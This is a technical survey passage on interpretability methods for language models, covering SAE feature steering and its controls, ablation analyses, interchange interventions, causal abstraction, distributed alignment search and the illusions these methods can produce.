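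Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a different method. They labelled each feature with the tag that best fitted its activity, choosing from tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With tags from several of the forums, steering scored close to LoRA, though still below prompting. Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference.

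So a label based on activations can predict a feature's effect quite well, at least for topics. This is some evidence against a sharp split between detecting a concept and producing it. But prompting also scored higher with these labels, which suggests some of the gain came from easier concepts. A topic like baseball also has its own vocabulary, so we can learn little from this result about whether such labels would predict effects for doubt or deception.

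The link between label quality and steering is weaker across whole dictionaries. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each one's average label score with its AxBench score. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with better labels steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

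They also selected features by how much amplifying them sharpens or flattens the model's next-token probabilities, regardless of which tokens are affected. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when selecting by output score. Label scores did not predict how much an SAE gained from the selection (tau was -0.069). In the abstract, they claim more broadly that the correlation between interpretability and steering performance vanishes after selection, but they tested the correlation with the percentage gain.

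### One feature, removed in many contexts

AxBench averages over instructions, so a feature can score well on it even if its effect differs from one instruction to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured this variation directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026), using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

It uses ablation. For each context $c$ in which feature $j$ is active, they run the model once with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in place of the activation, and once with the same reconstruction minus the feature. They then subtract one set of token scores from the other:

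$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}\!\left(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_j\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,j}\right) - \phi^{(c)}\!\left(\hat{\mathbf{x}}\right).$$

Here $\phi^{(c)}$ is the rest of the model in that context, and $\Delta_j^{(c)}$ has one entry per vocabulary token. Both runs use the reconstruction, so the difference does not include the SAE's reconstruction error.

The edit always has the same direction because it subtracts a multiple of the same decoder column. If $\Delta_j^{(c)}$ points in different directions in different contexts, the later layers must cause the difference.

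Hoang and colleagues collected up to 64 of these vectors per feature and looked for a pattern in their directions. The simplest measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, which is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the same tokens in the same proportions, and near 0 if the shifts have nothing in common. When no single direction fit, they looked for other patterns, such as effects that point in opposite directions along one line, or a small set of directions that can be combined to give every effect.

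#### Values and pointers

The researchers borrow two terms from programming. A value-like feature carries the same information wherever it is active, as a feature for Paris would. A pointer-like feature supports the same operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a phrase.

They looked for both kinds in three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The value-like features came from a task about which country a city is in. The pointer-like ones came from four tasks: copying a word, finding a label, applying a made-up rule and translating, although translation also depends on vocabulary the model learned in training. To count as pointer-like, a feature had to be active at the last token of at least 90% of a task's examples, and just as reliably across different prompt formats and word lists.

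The table leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones.

| Effect of removing the feature | Pointer-like, all SAEs (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One steady direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Mostly within a few directions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
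| Two-way line or separate clusters | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Spread over many directions | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No pattern fitted | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

Steering a feature rarely has effects in one steady direction, and this holds for every group and SAE. The groups differ in how often the effects stay within a few directions, which is common for value-like features in two of the SAEs and extremely rare for pointer-like features. The large numbers in the bottom row limit how much we can conclude about typical features.

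The pointer-like features still affect the model's accuracy. On the label-finding task, removing nine of them together from the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the chosen features lowered accuracy by 4 to 82 percentage points, more than removing the matched ones did.

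#### Why an operation has no steady direction

Suppose a copying feature raises the score of whichever word the model should copy by 2, and affects nothing else. Removing the feature lowers the score of "apple" by 2 when the word to copy is "apple", and the score of "car" by 2 when it is "car". These two effects have no token in common, so their cosine similarity is 0. Averaged over 1,000 contexts with 1,000 different words, each word's score falls by only 0.002. The feature has the same function in every context, but no list of promoted tokens could describe it, and adding the same values to the output scores in every context could not reproduce its effect.

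Hoang and colleagues suggest that fixed steering vectors may be insufficient for controlling operations like copying. That seems likely for a vector that acts directly on the output, but it is less clear for the feature's own direction in layer 12, because later layers could turn the same added vector into "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Their experiments removed features but did not amplify them, so the question is still open.

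The analysis undermines the habit of treating a consistent effect on the output as a sign of a good feature. A "wait" detector that promotes "wait" wherever it is active would be one of the few features whose effect has a consistent direction. But a feature for rethinking might lower the score of a wrong digit in one solution and raise the score of "unless" in another, so its effects would look like noise.

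Some of the pointer-like features may also be surface features. Rule-task prompts end in "A:" and translation prompts end in something like "German:", so a feature that detects a colon at the end of a prompt would pass the 90% rule on both. The matched controls are partial evidence against this, since they were active about as often and did much less harm.

### Readable variables that steering does not move

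In other cases researchers find a clear representation but fail to steer with it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, in which human gamblers and investors tend to take more risks while a loss exists only on paper and fewer once they have settled it.

To find this variable in Gemma 3 4B, they subtracted the average layer-18 activation on texts about open outcomes from the average on texts about settled ones. In 91.1% of 756 new pairs of texts, the settled version scored higher along the resulting direction. On prompts that ask the model to place a bet or choose an investment risk, the figure was 80.6%.

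They then steered along the direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. At each of five strengths, the median change was zero for both the wager and the risk level. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "open". If the direction controlled risk-taking, steering one way should raise the wager and steering the other way should lower it.

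Steering did slightly change how the model described the situation. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model whether an outcome was settled, the share of "settled" answers was 12.0% after a push towards "open", 14.0% without steering and 19.8% after a push towards "settled". They treat this result only as a diagnostic, because some prompts contained the instruction twice and the direction came from a slightly different set of texts.

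Their preferred explanation is that the model tracks whether an outcome is settled but does not use this when it picks a number. The evidence fits that explanation, but it comes from only one layer and from edits at only the last token. The pushes may also have been too small. Settled and open versions of the betting prompts differed on average by 137 along the direction, and the pushes ranged from 50 to 150. If both figures are on the same scale, most of the pushes were smaller than that average difference.

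*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also reports a mismatch between reading and steering. It compares the coefficients used to discover features with the measured effects of steering. The median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the size of the steering effect, and the coefficient and the effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

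### Steering that moves more than its target

Researchers who steer with a sentiment feature normally check the sentiment of the output. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, also checked for changes in other concepts. They generated sentences from a grammar that let them label four concepts exactly: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. On ordinary correlational tests the SAE features looked specific, because most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features.

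For each value of a concept, such as "positive" or "past", they chose the feature with the largest estimated effect and set it to five times its maximum. They used classifiers trained on the model's last layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. Selectivity is the shift in the target divided by the sum of the shifts in all unrelated concepts. It averaged 0.25 to 0.32 for two standard types of SAE. At 0.25, the unrelated shifts add up to four times the intended one. Since there are seven to nine unrelated values, each moved roughly half as much as the target on average.

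The effect of steering with two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The features therefore barely interacted, but each one still disturbed several concepts. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to test independence at the output rather than infer it from directions that don't overlap. They measured these effects with classifiers applied to the last layer, which may overstate or understate what a reader would notice in the text.

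### Controls for a steering claim

#### Random directions of the same size

A random steering vector can do surprisingly well if the researcher tunes it. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), language-specific vectors brought accuracy on a set of multilingual maths problems to 65.87%, while random vectors of the same length reached 62.43%. Searching for the best layer, strength and position can partly adapt even a random direction to the task, so a fair control needs the same search as the real feature.

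Steering in a random direction can also have a consistent effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that some of the larger Qwen models drift towards English under random steering, though usually less than when steered with a language direction. The useful measure is how much the feature's effect differs from the effects of a large sample of random directions, preferably matched to the spread of real activations. Ma and colleagues did not make this comparison when they steered reasoning features.

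#### Several strengths

Steering at one strength can confirm a label that steering at another strength would refute. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature labelled as the model's disclaimer that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?" contained a disclaimer. If the label were right, strengthening the feature should have kept that rate high, but it fell to 34.4% and then to zero, and the model began to write about deep contemplation.

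A disclaimer feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner example. Weakening it moderately made disclaimers less common and raised the share of answers using "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Such switches may be unusual. No other coherent case appeared in a screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, although most of the text was already becoming incoherent at the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

#### Fluency

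Standard checks for broken text flag very short outputs and outputs that repeat the same word or character many times. They flagged none of Qwen's 96 contemplative answers, but only 12 of these avoided repeating phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Much of the apparent change of voice was a loop of contemplative phrases. Measures of repeated phrases and vocabulary would catch this, and *Many Are My Names* adds a check that the effect appears both with and without randomness in how the model picks its words.

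#### Unrelated behaviours

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also asked Qwen for a tomato soup recipe, instructions for changing a tyre and an explanation of a car engine. At the strength they used, suppressing any one of three features (for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder) left these answers intact. When they suppressed all three together, the recipe had meaningless codes in place of ingredients.

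Across all prompts, including the introspective ones, 7 of 72 answers contained such codes. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced them in 6 of 2,400 answers. Five other sets of three features never produced them, but damaged the text in other ways. The three features' labels give no reason to expect an effect on soup recipes. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) examines whether simple statistics of a feature can predict such effects on unrelated text before anyone steers with it.

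#### Outcomes that do not depend on keywords

Even careful studies often count words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen detected disclaimers with a list of ten text patterns, so they would have missed a disclaimer in unusual wording. A judge model avoids fixed lists but also makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts that AxBench's judge gave a concept rating of 0 even though they matched the target topic.

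For abstract features, it is better to measure whether the model succeeds at a task. To test a "rethinking" feature, a researcher could plant an error in a half-finished solution, stop the model from writing any form of "wait", and count how often it corrects the error with and without steering. A feature that works only by making the model write "wait" would then no longer increase corrections. If steering with the feature still made corrections more frequent, and steering with random vectors of the same size did not, the feature would be doing more than promoting the word.

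## Swapping internal states between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces a value inside the model with the one from its run on another input, so researchers don't have to choose how strong to make the change, as they do with steering. It also allows a stricter test, because researchers can use a proposed explanation to predict exactly which answer the model should give after the swap.

### Comparing a network with a simpler algorithm

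The theory behind these tests is called causal abstraction. It compares a network with a short algorithm that has a few named variables, such as "is the speaker correcting an error?". The network is the low-level model and the algorithm is the high-level model. A map, written $\tau$, translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, require that

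$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{I}(b)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I)}\big(\tau(b)\big)$$

for every input $b$ and every intervention $I$. On the left, the researcher changes the internal state of the network $\mathcal{N}$ and then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates first and makes the matching change in the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, extend the theory to cover SAEs and steering as well.

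Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so Millière and Buckner describe the practical aim as approximate abstraction. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Each test uses a base input $b$, on which the model runs, and a source input $s$, which supplies the replacement state. For a set $D$ of such pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{V\leftarrow V(s)}\big(\tau(b)\big)\Big],$$

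where $V$ is a variable in the algorithm, $Z$ is the part of the network's state that supposedly holds it, and the comparison concerns only the final answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. Lower scores need a baseline. If a variable has two values and the pairs are random, about half of them share the same value, and a swap that does nothing gets all of those right.

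Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why $Z$ need not be a set of neurons. It computes "P and Q" from two inputs that are 0 or 1, using two neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q,\qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q.$$

The network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Take the base $p=0, q=1$ and the source $p=1, q=1$. Copying $h_1$ from the source sets it to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is still "false". This shows that $h_1$ doesn't hold the value of P, because changing P to 1 should make the answer "true". The direction $(0.94, 0.34)$ holds P. Copying the value along that direction from the source gives the neurons values of 0.60 and 1.28, so the sum is 1.88 and the answer changes to "true".

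Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions automatically. If $\mathbf{x}_b$ and $\mathbf{x}_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, the edited activation is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}_b + \mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{R}\,(\mathbf{x}_s - \mathbf{x}_b).$$

$\mathbf{R}$ rotates the activation into new coordinates, $\mathbf{P}$ keeps the coordinates that belong to the variable and sets the others to zero, and $\mathbf{R}^{\top}$ rotates back. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and trains $\mathbf{R}$ so that the edited network gives the answers the algorithm predicts. The researcher must choose how many coordinates to assign to the variable, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number.

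### One pair of inputs that separates a word from a concept

Suppose DAS finds a subspace at the last token that seems to hold whether a speaker is correcting an error. It might instead hold the word "wait". A researcher can separate the two with a pair in which the word stays the same and the variable changes. Each text comes with a key that tells the model which letter to answer:

| | Text | Key | Normal answer |
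| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | "Wait, that sign is wrong." | A if the speaker is correcting an error, otherwise B | A |
| Base | "Wait here for the bus." | B if the speaker is correcting an error, otherwise A | A |

The researcher runs the model on the base and copies in the subspace from the source.

| What the subspace holds | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| The word "wait" | A |
| The letter the model is about to write | A |
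| Nothing that later layers use | A |
| Whether the speaker is correcting an error | B |

The reversed key matters. With the same key on both texts, the base would normally give B and the source A, and copying the finished answer would look just like copying the concept. (The entity-binding experiments separated position, name and answer with a similar conflict between texts.)

One pair is not enough, because the texts also differ in the words "sign" and "wrong". A better base is "Wait on the wrong side of that sign", which contains "wait", "sign" and "wrong" but no correction. The researcher also needs pairs that change the word and keep the concept, such as "Hold on, that sign is wrong" and "Wait, that sign is wrong". Swapping the subspace between these texts should not change the answer. A subspace that has no effect on the answer would also pass, so these pairs are informative only alongside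 pairs where the answer should change.

### An abstract relation made of two words

Even a perfect score can hide a representation of words. Geiger and colleagues found this by comparing two networks.

The first was a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. It should answer "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, each representing whether one of the pairs matches. DAS found subspaces for these variables in the first layer with an IIA of up to 100%, compared with at most 73% for groups of ordinary neurons.

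The second was BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ by one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The proposed variable is whether the first word entails the second. Here it does, because every taxi is a car. In layer 9, a 256-dimensional subspace for this variable also reached 100%.

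Then they searched inside each subspace for a smaller one that held only the identity of one input. Inside the entailment subspace, they found one for a single word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. Inside the equality subspace, the same search for the first object gave an IIA of about 50%, or chance. They concluded that the equality network represents equality itself, while BERT's "entailment" subspace is a data structure that holds the identities of two words. Copying both words also transfers their entailment relation, because later layers can compute it from the words.

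The equality scores are the best of three runs on training data, and a failed search for a linear subspace is weaker evidence than a successful one. The BERT result is harder to dispute, and it applies directly to the "wait" example. A subspace that stored the speaker's words could get a perfect IIA for "is correcting an error" if later layers compute what the words mean. Researchers who find a subspace for an abstract variable should therefore search within it for a representation of the words.

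### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (2024) builds a related check into a benchmark. It tests whether a method can find the part of a model's state that holds one attribute of an entity, such as the language people speak in a city, separately from its other attributes. Suppose the base text is about Paris and the source text is about Tokyo, and a researcher swaps a subspace that supposedly holds the country:

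| What the subspace holds | "Paris is in the country of" | "People in Paris speak" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that later layers use | France | French |
| The identity of the city | Japan | Japanese |
| Only the country | Japan | French |

An ordinary IIA test on the first question cannot distinguish the last two rows. *RAVEL* scores a method on both changing the intended attribute and leaving the others unchanged, so a subspace that merely stores "Tokyo" scores poorly on the second. Among the methods the paper tested on Llama2-7B, the best was a version of DAS trained on both goals at once.

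The benchmark assumes that the attributes should be separable. If a model derived the language from the country, a correct swap of the country would change the language too, and the benchmark would count that as an error. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model stores the attributes together.

### Pathways that are normally dormant

A swap can give the predicted answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three neurons that copies its input $x$ to its output:

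$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first neuron is disconnected, which means its value depends on the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, so it would affect the output if it were active, but its value is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5. The hidden states are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Copying the third neuron gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Now swap along the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third neuron entirely. The two states differ along $\mathbf{v}$ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds

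$$\tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}\,\mathbf{v} = (2,\,2,\,0)$$

and produces the state $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly the same. The difference in the disconnected neuron has switched on the dormant one. The diagonal direction for doubt, which passed four of the five criteria for a high-level feature, works in the same way.

#### The effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a shop, John gives some milk to someone, and the text stops before naming the recipient. The model should write "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to pick the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 had seemed to play no significant part.

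Their pairs contained the same words and differed only in the order of the first two names, so a swap could not succeed by carrying over a different word. They used DAS to find one direction in the feed-forward block and another in the residual stream. The middle column shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds. At 100%, the model no longer prefers either name on average.

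| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward block, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

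The feed-forward direction depends heavily on its disconnected part. Such parts are easy to find in the feed-forward block because it turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. A similar direction worked even after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, which is strong evidence that the method can create the effect it reports. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. It was also close to the direction that most affects the later attention heads (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions). Makelov and colleagues accept it as faithful.

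#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" because they regard such effects as discoveries about how networks represent things. They also argue that the test would reject the good direction in the three-neuron example. Removing the part of $(0,0,1)$ that does not affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

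This calculation depends on using the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. If the remainder is rescaled to that length, the swap adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The test still doesn't distinguish the faithful direction from the misleading one. The output depends only on the direction $(0,2,1)$, so the remainder of the misleading direction rescales to the same vector and passes too. Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles in the toy network are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the faithful one. They base their argument on real models, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

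For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues point to the last column of the table. GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right, so they interpret an IIA of 4%, about what they got themselves, as a failure to find any structure. They add that the preference measure can fall by half when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but the model typically starts at odds of 33 to 1 on these sentences. A 46.7% reduction in the measure would bring those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, a substantial change even though it seldom changes the answer.

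Both groups agree that this feed-forward block carries little or no information about name position, and a researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled. Makelov and colleagues also used directions to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of those directions. Here Wu and colleagues object instead that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. This is a good reason to test on new pairs, although the name-position experiment did use new names, objects and sentence templates, and its direction still worked largely through the disconnected part.

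*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that interventions often produce states that the model would never reach by itself. Some of these departures are harmless because they lie in directions that do not affect behaviour, while others activate hidden pathways. The second kind is informative about what a model can be made to do, but misleading about why it gave an answer.

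### Maps that can fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction on the map, the definition excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
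- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that would produce it.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The proof depends mainly on its assumptions about the layers. If each input has its own internal state, a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. It can assign any value of any variable to each state, and after a swap it can send the result to a state that gives the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The proof shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

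On the equality task, trained linear maps had much lower interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the third layer than in the first, which seems to show where the network computes equality. With non-linear maps, that difference disappeared and IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80%.

They also tested Pythia language models on the task of naming the right person. Non-linear maps aligned randomly initialised models of every size they tried almost perfectly with an algorithm for the task. These models cannot solve the task, so the experiments succeed even where the theorem's last assumption fails. In the 410-million-parameter model, an 8-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly along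 with the model's accuracy.

A flexible map makes it especially hard to separate concepts from words. If the activation holds only the words of a sentence, the map can compute from them whether the speaker is correcting an error and store the result in a separate coordinate, so the concept would be in the map rather than the model.

#### What a linear map buys and costs

Restricting the map to rotations prevents most of this. A rotation cannot compute much by itself, so a high score must come mainly from structure in the network, and differences between layers become informative again. However, Geiger and colleagues found that while DAS could not raise the IIA on small random networks, it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Sutter and colleagues also saw linear maps score higher than the network's own accuracy, and suggested that such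 maps may partly learn the task.

However, a linear search misses anything the model represents non-linearly, and some concepts do seem to be represented that way, so a low score is hard to interpret. Sutter and colleagues found that the equality network's hidden states seem to contain the first object's identity, although every map they tried scored about 50% on it. They know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, and recommend a linear one only when there is reason to think the model represents the concept linearly.

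Testing on new material helps with any kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear maps had low IIA. A researcher who reports a subspace for a concept should at least test it on words absent from training and run the same search on a network with random weights.

### When a part does more than the whole

Another problem with DAS, even with linear maps and new test pairs, is that swapping the learned part of an activation often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this happens and measures it in fourteen models.

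The effect of a swap is the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the difference between the source's activation and the base's, and let $\mathbf{w}$ be the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each direction. To a first approximation, swapping the whole activation has the effect $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, and swapping along a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1 has the effect $(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})(\mathbf{d}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta})$. In this approximation, the effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole swap. So if the whole swap has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 3, the effects of the other directions must add up to −2.

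For instance, if $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{w} = (1, 4.9)$, the input changes only the first coordinate, but the output is far more sensitive to the second. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the two vectors, at about $(0.77, 0.63)$.

| What is swapped | Change in first coordinate | Change in second coordinate | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The learned direction | 0.6 | 0.49 | $0.6 + 4.9 \times 0.49 = 3$ |
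| Everything else | 0.4 | −0.49 | $0.4 - 4.9 \times 0.49 = -2$ |
| The whole activation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping only the component along the learned direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation because it moves the second coordinate, which changing the input did not affect. Swapping the whole activation leaves that coordinate unchanged because the other components cancel the movement. The larger effect therefore does not suggest that the direction isolates a concept better than the whole activation does.

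If $\theta$ is the angle between $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, the most that one direction can do, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The median angle just before the output was 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, excluding a model that caps its output scores. At that angle, swapping a single direction could have 3.3 times the effect of swapping the whole state.

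#### Changing only the training objective

The usual training loss for DAS, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a larger effect until the model is nearly certain of the source's answer. Just before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, so the correct effect size is known. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, with a median of 1.6 to 3.0 times the correct size, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that targets the correct size, the results were a median of 3% away from it, so the excess comes mostly from the cross-entropy loss.

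Deeper inside six smaller models, swapping only the direction learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In a movie review, for example, swapping the whole activation at the word "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire input did, while swapping the learned direction moved it 86% as far. Almost all of the difference disappeared when the researchers held the later attention patterns fixed, so the direction seems to work by making the model attend more to that word.

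DAS also had an effect at 4,300 places where swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even together with one other region of the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Training DAS with a squared-error loss that targeted the whole activation's effect at each place brought the learned effects close to that target again.

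DAS might justifiably have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation if the activation also contains a second feature that works against the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on grammatical number. Some standard pairs, such as "senators" and "minister", change the noun as well as its number. On new pairs that changed only the number, the median effect of DAS was still 1.20 to 2.14 times that of swapping the whole activation, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 times on the standard pairs. They concede that the new pairs can't separate number from some other property of plural words.

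#### The CausalGym ranking

This matters for published comparisons such as CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks that ranks methods by the size of their effects. DAS ranks first, with a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of swapping the whole activation, depending on model size.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes the base and source positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the tasks. With the order corrected, the scores of simpler methods, such as the difference between two group averages, rose to about that of the whole activation. DAS still scored higher than the whole activation on all 19. The researchers then rebuilt the benchmark's results for six models and compared DAS with the whole activation in the places where DAS did best. DAS led by as much there as in the ranking, so its lead does not come from finding better places to intervene.

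CausalGym also measures selectivity, which is a method's score on the real task minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS did better than swapping the whole activation on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models. DAS's first place in this ranking is therefore poor evidence that it locates a concept more precisely.

IIA can miss the problem because it measures only whether the answer changed. Just before the output, in about half of the cases where DAS had too large an effect, it also had significantly higher accuracy than swapping the whole activation. In many of the other cases, both methods were right on every pair, so accuracy could not distinguish them.

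#### A check to report with every learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the learned effect with a reference: the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place, either alone or with one other region of the layer, whichever is larger on the training pairs. They suggest reporting the learned effect divided by this reference and attributing anything significantly above 1 to the training objective. If the reference is not above zero, they advise against treating the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that place. They also advise repeating the swap with attention held fixed. The full procedure takes at most five runs of the model per pair.

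The results for the movie review show why the ratio is useful. Effects are shares of the effect of replacing the entire input.

| Place | Learned direction | Whole activation | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none |
| Just before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

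"Cherished" in layer 10 looks like a better location for sentiment than "sweet" in layer 8 when judged by the learned effects alone, but a worse one when judged by the whole activation.

However, a ratio near 1 does not show that the direction is the right one, as Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge, because their check measures only the size of an effect. The misleading direction in the three-neuron network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The check would flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in GPT-2, because its effect is larger than that of the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%).

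The check can't separate a concept from a word either, because the whole activation carries both. The positive and negative reviews in this example differ in their adjective and verb, so a swap at "sweet" may transfer information about the word, the review's sentiment, or both. To separate them, a researcher could use a base review such as "The only sweet thing about this movie was the popcorn", which keeps the adjective but reverses the opinion.

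## Whether later computation uses the edited value

When a swap changes a model's answer, the model may have computed the new answer from the changed internal value, or the edit may have pushed the model directly towards that answer. A researcher can distinguish the two by changing the supposed variable and then varying what the model has to do next.

Suppose a model keeps a running total, now at 5, and an edit should change it to 7.

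| What the edit did | Answer after "add 3" | Answer after "double it" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 | 10 |
| Pushed the model towards "10" | 10 | 10 |
| Changed the total to 7 | 10 | 14 |

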